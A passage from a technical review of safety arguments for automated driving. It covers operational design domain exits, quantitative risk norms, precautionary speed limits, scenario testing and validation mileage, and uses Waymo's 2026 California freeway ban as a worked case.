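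Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, likewise call ODD exits inevitable in an open environment. They sketch a safety argument for automated trucks that drive between logistics hubs, with an ODD that includes motorways and slip roads but excludes heavy snowfall. The makers have to show that the truck measures these conditions correctly, recognises an ODD exit from the measurements, and then performs the manoeuvre that leads to an MRC. The general template on which they built the example lacked the last claim, although a truck can detect snow correctly and still fail to stop.

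Loba and colleagues suggest two indicators for checking the argument after deployment: how often the truck fails to detect heavy snowfall, and how often a manoeuvre it starts ends in an MRC. If the truck misses snowfall too often, its makers may have to change the sensors or restrict the ODD further. A company can use these indicators to measure the residual risk, but the truck's own records will not include the snowfall it missed. The company would need an independent source, such as weather stations along the route. The example is minimal, and Loba and colleagues report no data from real trucks.

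A truck that unexpectedly meets heavy snow has to reach an MRC in conditions that its makers excluded from the ODD. The makers therefore need some evidence that the stopping manoeuvre works outside the ODD, even if they never show that normal driving does.

Another approach replaces the domain's fixed boundary with a continuously updated estimate of confidence. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, study a car that parks itself and uses a neural network to detect obstacles. They first trace hazards back to measurable conditions such as fog, rain and lighting. A Bayesian network, a model of how these factors influence one another's probabilities, then combines current measurements with information about the detector and its training data. It estimates how likely the detector is to work correctly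 and how uncertain that estimate is. A car could slow down as this confidence falls instead of waiting for a limit to be crossed.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also use simulations to refine the limits automatically. Under one of the resulting rules, the car is outside its ODD when the vehicle lighting exceeds a certain brightness. This rule might reflect glare or a quirk of the simulated data, so engineers would want to review such rules before relying on them.

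### Waymo's cars in a closed work zone

In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the robotaxi company Waymo from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The DMV cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. Waymo emphasised that the Highway 101 incidents involved no collisions or injuries, and it paused freeway driving in its other markets. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second halt to Waymo's freeway rides in California that year.

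It is unclear whether any of these events was an ODD exit. Waymo had allowed its cars on freeways in five areas, including the San Francisco Bay Area (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*), so being on a freeway did not in itself put them outside their ODD. Entering a closed work zone may have done so, depending on how Waymo's ODD treats closures, but neither the DMV's reported reasons nor the company's reply settles this. If the ODD excludes closures, the cars failed to foresee or recognise an exit; otherwise, they drove inadequately in conditions they were supposed to handle.

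A static definition of the domain could not have prevented the incidents on its own. A map can show a closure only after someone has reported it, and officers slowing traffic create a moving boundary. The cars had to recognise both on the road. They also had no driver to hand over to, so the warning distance did not need to include time for a driver to take over, but stopping became the main response. Stopping from 105 km/h at 2 m/s² takes about 213 metres. Three cars entered the same closure, which suggests that such failures are not independent. Cars with the same software and map are likely to make the same mistake, so a maker should be careful about treating each car's success as separate evidence.

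The DMV's restriction replaced a boundary that the cars had repeatedly failed to recognise with one that can be marked on a map. A robotaxi can determine whether a road is a freeway far more reliably than whether a row of cones closes it. But the restriction stops the whole freeway service, including the many trips that would have met no construction. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that it will stay until Waymo corrects the problems. It covers both the driverless-testing and deployment permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), so Waymo cannot use driverless trips on California's freeways to show that a correction works.

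## Linking the domain to risk requirements and validation

A car can drive unsafely even if it never leaves its ODD, so its makers have to decide how many accidents they accept within it, make the car drive within that limit, and gather evidence before launch that it will. The Swedish group proposed a quantitative risk norm in 2020, then a way of choosing speeds that meet the norm, and in 2025 a safety argument that links both to the ODD. Törngren did not co-author the paper on the norm.

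### Budgets for accidents

Under ISO 26262, engineers start from the usual list of hazards and situations. For each combination, they rate how severe the injury would be, how often the situation arises and how well the people involved could avoid the harm. These ratings determine how strict the safety requirement is.

Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, use a braking example to explain why this suits an ADS badly. Suppose a fault limits a car's braking to 4 m/s² on dry asphalt. A human driver who expects stronger braking may hit a pedestrian. An ADS that detects the reduced braking capacity can slow down and leave longer gaps. If its makers have programmed it to avoid braking harder than 3 m/s² for comfort, it will rarely need more than 4. The danger from the fault therefore depends on how the ADS drives, which the engineers have yet to design.

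Warg and colleagues start instead from a quantitative risk norm (QRN), which sets a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, such as light injuries, severe injuries and deaths. The norm can also include near misses and dented bodywork, for which people accept higher frequencies. Engineers then sort all incidents into types by who is involved and how fast they collide. Each type becomes one safety goal, such as a maximum frequency for collisions with pedestrians and cyclists at under 10 km/h.

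If *f*ₖ is the frequency of incident type *k*, *p*ⱼₖ the share of those incidents that end in consequence class *j*, and *L*ⱼ the limit for that class, the norm requires for every class that

Σₖ *p*ⱼₖ *f*ₖ < *L*ⱼ.

In one of the paper's invented examples, 70% of slow collisions with pedestrians cause light injuries and 30% cause moderate ones. Suppose the makers allow one such collision per million hours, which gives 3 × 10⁻⁷ moderate injuries an hour. If faster collisions add another 3 × 10⁻⁷, the total is 6 × 10⁻⁷, which exceeds a limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The makers could meet the limit by cutting slow collisions by a little over a third.

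Unlike a list of hazards, the list of incident types is guaranteed to cover any conceivable incident, because each branch of the classification divides everything that could happen and includes a category such as "other" for whatever remains. Warg and colleagues acknowledge that incidents the ADS provokes between other road users are harder to define.

However, the classification is complete only for outcomes. It does not help engineers anticipate situations such as a mattress in the middle lane, and Warg and colleagues expect them to keep analysing scenarios and failures while they design the system. The norm also leaves some choices to politics and ethics. Warg and colleagues set no acceptable number of deaths, and they warn that makers could hardly let children account for the whole budget for deaths on the grounds that children are harder to avoid hitting.

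### Choosing a speed that fits the budget

Precautionary safety uses a risk norm, which limits accidents per hour across a fleet, to determine how fast each car may drive, for example into the next bend. Engineers predict how often each loss event, an accident or near-accident of a defined type, would occur at a given speed and compare the result with the norm. The car then drives no faster than the norm allows, even when its sensors detect no danger.

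In *Uncertainty Aware Data Driven Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (2022), Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and colleagues apply this to an example with one adverse event and a perception system that sometimes fails. They model how often the event and the failures occur, then derive the highest safe speed from statistical confidence limits rather than the best estimates alone. As the fleet collects data, the estimates become more certain and the car may be able to drive faster.

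As a made-up example, suppose the norm allows one collision with an animal per 10 million hours. If the car drives 10,000 hours without meeting an animal, its makers can be 95% confident only that it meets fewer than three per 10,000 hours. To satisfy the norm, it may then hit at most one in 3,000 of the animals it meets. In simulations it hits one in 4,000 at 50 km/h, one in 1,000 at 60 km/h and one in 400 at 70 km/h, so it must stay at 50 km/h. If it has met two animals after 100,000 hours, the upper limit on encounters falls to 0.63 per 10,000 hours. The car may now hit about one in 630, so it can drive at 60 km/h.

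A new ADS would therefore drive slowly at first. Gyllenhammar and colleagues accept this initial loss of performance in the supplement to their 2025 review. This seems reasonable, since the alternative is to drive at a speed that nobody has yet shown to be safe.

The limits can also change from moment to moment. In *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs*, Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues study a situation where a pedestrian steps into the road while another vehicle follows the car. Braking hard could cause a rear-end collision, so the ADS has to plan for gentler braking, which lowers its maximum speed. With no vehicle behind, it may brake harder and drive faster. In the 2026 journal article, Gyllenhammar and colleagues simulate the same two kinds of collision and set separate limits for several levels of injury. Many more kinds of collision can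 happen on a city street, and it remains an open question whether the method scales to a complete ADS.

### The nine goals of the 2025 argument

The 2025 safety argument combines the norm, precautionary safety and the ODD. Gyllenhammar and colleagues present it in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which engineers divide a claim, called a goal, into smaller ones until evidence can support each. They build on a 2008 argument by Andrzej Wardziński, who proposed that a vehicle adapt its decisions to a continuously updated estimate of its situation.

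| Goal | What the makers must show | Research gaps listed |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | The ADS is acceptably safe to operate | None |
| G2 | It statistically fulfils the risk norm during operation | None |
| G3 | The norm covers all applicable loss events in the ODD | None |
| G4 | The situation awareness model is accurate and its uncertainties are reliable | Estimating the capabilities of sensors, perception and vehicle; making the model reliable; deploying anomaly detection |
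| G5 | Driving within the precautionary limits fulfils the norm | Extending the method to all loss events and a full ADS |
| G6 | The model correctly includes those limits | How to build them in |
| G7 | The car drives according to that model | A simplified model that can run in the car |
| G8 | The models are valid within the ODD | Safety implications of continuous data collection |
| G9 | The car remains within its ODD | None |

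The car is acceptably safe (G1) if the norm covers every loss event (G2) and the car meets the norm (G3). The other six goals support G2.

For G4, the uncertainty the car assigns to its estimates must be accurate. If the model gives a 99% probability that the next lane is empty, the lane should be empty in 99 out of 100 such cases. The model must also cover the car's own capabilities, such as how far a dirty camera can see. Gyllenhammar and colleagues regard this as an open question for perception that relies on machine learning.

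G5 requires engineers to estimate the probability of every loss event, compare it with the norm, and show that their simulation tools are reliable. It also rests on the stated assumption that they have properly considered all statistically relevant adverse events. An adverse event, such as a child running into the road, may lead to a loss event, such as a collision. With the risk norm, engineers do not have to list hazards when they write the requirements, but they must do much of the same work here, because they cannot calculate how often the car hits children without modelling how children come to be in the road. The assumption about adverse events seems the weakest point of the claim to completeness.

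G6 and G7 concern how the car uses the limits. One part of the software could propose paths and another could accept or reject them, which needs less computing. Alternatively, the planner could search for the best path within the limits, which should give better driving but requires much more detailed calculations. Both approaches need a simplified model because a car cannot run the full risk analysis at every moment.

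The argument has no solution nodes, the elements of the notation that refer to evidence, and Gyllenhammar and colleagues leave the concrete solutions to future work. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety case as the argument together with the documents it refers to as evidence and context. By that definition, Gyllenhammar and colleagues' 2025 work is a template for part of a safety case. Loba and colleagues also call for a separate argument for trusting each step, which Gyllenhammar and colleagues list as future work.

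### Three jobs for the ODD

G3 requires the loss events to be exhaustive within the ODD. The "other" category ensures that every event belongs to a category, but engineers still need the ODD to set the numbers. A feature limited to 60 km/h will have few pedestrian collisions at the top of a 10 to 70 km/h range. If engineers raise the limit to 70, more of the collisions in that range will be fatal, so they have to recalculate the shares *p*ⱼₖ even though the list of incident types stays the same.

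G8 requires the models to be valid within the ODD. Engineers have to match them to the ODD at the start and re-evaluate them whenever it changes. For example, a model of animals fitted to a fenced ring motorway would allow dangerous speeds on a forest road. Gyllenhammar and colleagues hope that makers can update such a model without repeating the safety work on perception, as long as the interfaces between the parts remain valid. This may be optimistic, because a new model can change the car's speed and therefore what its cameras have to recognise in time.

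G9 requires the car to stay within its ODD, using the strategies from the 2020 paper. If it leaves, the models behind G4 to G8 may no longer hold, and the car could calculate a precise speed limit from the wrong numbers. The argument's table of research gaps contains nothing on G9, although some risk of leaving the ODD will always remain, according to the text. Estimating that risk in the norm's units would strengthen the argument.

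### One limit for faults and inadequate functions

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, classifies scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Engineers can address known hazardous scenarios by improving the system or restricting its ODD. They have to search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The ODD narrows this search. If it excludes snow, engineers need not look for every way the car could misread a snowy junction, but they still have to study what happens when snow starts to fall.

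The 2020 paper on the norm and the 2025 argument both connect to SOTIF through the vehicle-level limits, without using these categories. The 2025 argument can claim to cover both standards because, as the 2020 paper explains, all causes count against one budget, including design faults, random hardware failures and the performance limitations of a sensor. If a car hits a lorry, the collision counts once against the norm, whether the cause was a corroded connector or a camera dazzled by the sun.

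Warg and colleagues go further and argue that an ADS needs no separate SOTIF hazard analysis. An automatic emergency brake can cause harm while working as specified, for example when it brakes for a pedestrian with a heavy truck close behind. An ADS has a much broader task, to drive safely from A to B, so any unsafe behaviour deviates from its specification.

The claim is convincing about how to write requirements, but it helps less with gathering evidence. A supplier can use a test bench to measure how often a connector fails, but how often the sun dazzles a camera depends on the roads, the season and the time of day. Makers still have to search for such weaknesses within the ODD, whatever they call the analysis.

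### Tests that start in the wrong place

In the supplement, Gyllenhammar and colleagues describe testing with three overlapping sets of scenarios. *A* contains all scenarios possible in the intended ODD, *G* those that engineers have identified or generated, and *C* those that are critical to safety. The most useful tests lie in all three. A scenario in *A* and *C* but outside *G* is a danger that nobody has tested. Testing a scenario in *G* but outside *A* is wasted effort, because it cannot occur in the intended ODD.

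The ADS's own decisions affect which tests are relevant. Suppose a test begins with the car passing parked vans at 50 km/h as a child steps out. If the ADS always slows to 25 km/h beside parked vans, it never enters that starting state. The test therefore lies outside *A*, and its result is irrelevant whether the car passes or fails.

Tests that start in states the car would never enter can distort the results considerably. If a car fails 10 of 1,000 tests but 300 of them start in such states, only 700 are relevant, and its failure rate on those could be anywhere from 0% to 1.4%. Engineers could let the automated driving system drive up to each scenario by itself, but the simulation would then need realistic traffic for longer, and the critical situation may never occur. A new release that drives differently can also change which tests are relevant.

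Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren rate this as a fundamental challenge for scenario-based testing in *Collection of research gaps*, the working tables behind the review. They also list how to cover rare scenarios as an open question.

### How many hours a maker would need

Driving on real roads avoids artificial starting states but takes a very long time. Suppose a car leaves its ODD undetected once in 10,000 hours, or 10⁻⁴ times an hour, and each such exit has a 1% chance of injuring someone. The exits then cause 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ injuries an hour. If the norm allows 10⁻⁷, the exits alone exceed it tenfold. The makers would have to cut undetected exits to at most one in 100,000 hours to meet the norm, and further still to leave room for accidents inside the ODD.

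To show directly that the injury rate is below 10⁻⁷ an hour with 95% confidence, the makers need about 3 / 10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours without an injury. A thousand cars each driving ten hours a day would take just over eight years to do this. A single injury would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours, and a software update could make much of the earlier driving less relevant.

The test hours must also represent the ODD. Suppose rain makes up 10% of customers' driving but only 1% of the test hours. The makers then have 300,000 hours in rain, which is only enough to rule out injury rates above 10⁻⁵ an hour in those conditions. Averaged over all driving, rain could still contribute up to 10⁻⁶ injuries an hour, ten times the budget.

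Splitting the risk into the rate of undetected exits from the domain and the chance of injury per exit reduces the testing needed. About 300,000 hours of driving without an undetected exit would support a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, and about 300 representative exits without an injury would support a chance of injury below 1% per exit. The product of these bounds is 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour, with at least 90% confidence that both hold. A manufacturer could produce the 300 exits in simulation or on a test track. But the calculation covers only injuries from undetected exits, and the manufacturer would need an independent record of the driving conditions to know that no exit went undetected.

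### What the ODD eases

The 2025 review assesses methods for providing safety evidence against eight challenges. Its supporting documents rate the ODD as follows.

| Challenge | Effect of the ODD |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the environment | Fundamental challenge remains |
| Uncertainty about interaction with other road users | Fundamental challenge remains |
| Responsibility for all driving decisions | Could ease it |
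| Many interwoven functions | Could ease it |
| Adapting to degraded equipment | No benefit or obstacle listed |
| Very high dependability requirements | Could ease it |
| Validating machine-learning components | Might ease it |
| Frequent software releases | No benefit or obstacle listed |

An ODD bounds the environment, but some uncertainty about the environment remains. Engineers have to specify the ODD completely and appropriately, and they can overlook things. An ODD also cannot determine what another driver does in response to the ADS. It helps more by reducing the size of the task. For example, engineers do not have to write or test software for roundabouts if the car drives only on motorways.

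### Koopman's pitfalls

In 2019, Phil Koopman (later the opponent at Gyllenhammar's thesis defence) and two co-authors described common pitfalls in safety arguments for autonomous vehicles. Gyllenhammar and colleagues respond to several of these pitfalls in their 2025 argument.

Simulations may miss rare events. Gyllenhammar and colleagues address this with their exposure models and crash statistics, which work better for animals than for cut-ins because animals run onto the road whoever is driving. An event that nobody has thought of also has no exposure model, so this only partly solves the problem.

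Simulations may also rest on invalid data or models. Gyllenhammar and colleagues concede that validating the tools is an open challenge and requires particular care when highly safety-critical decisions depend on them. In *Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation* (2025), a paper without Törngren, Gyllenhammar, Åsljung and colleagues estimated injury probabilities for a degraded cruise control when other cars cut in. Their method needed less than a thousandth of the samples that ordinary random sampling required for comparable results. Makers could use it to study rare injuries with much less computation, but the estimates would still be wrong if the simulated drivers cut in more gently than real ones.

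Finally, formal proofs may rely on assumptions that do not hold on the road. Gyllenhammar and colleagues reply that the ODD, together with the matching of models to it under G8, can minimise violations of these assumptions. Their reply is persuasive for physical assumptions that the car can check. If a proof assumes that the car can brake at 5 m/s², the makers can exclude roads that are too slippery and have the car measure its grip. The reply is much less persuasive for assumptions about people. The makers can exclude pedestrian crossings from the ODD, but they cannot make other drivers obey the rules, and the 2025 argument includes a warning that an ADS may be unsafe if its makers assume that other drivers will.
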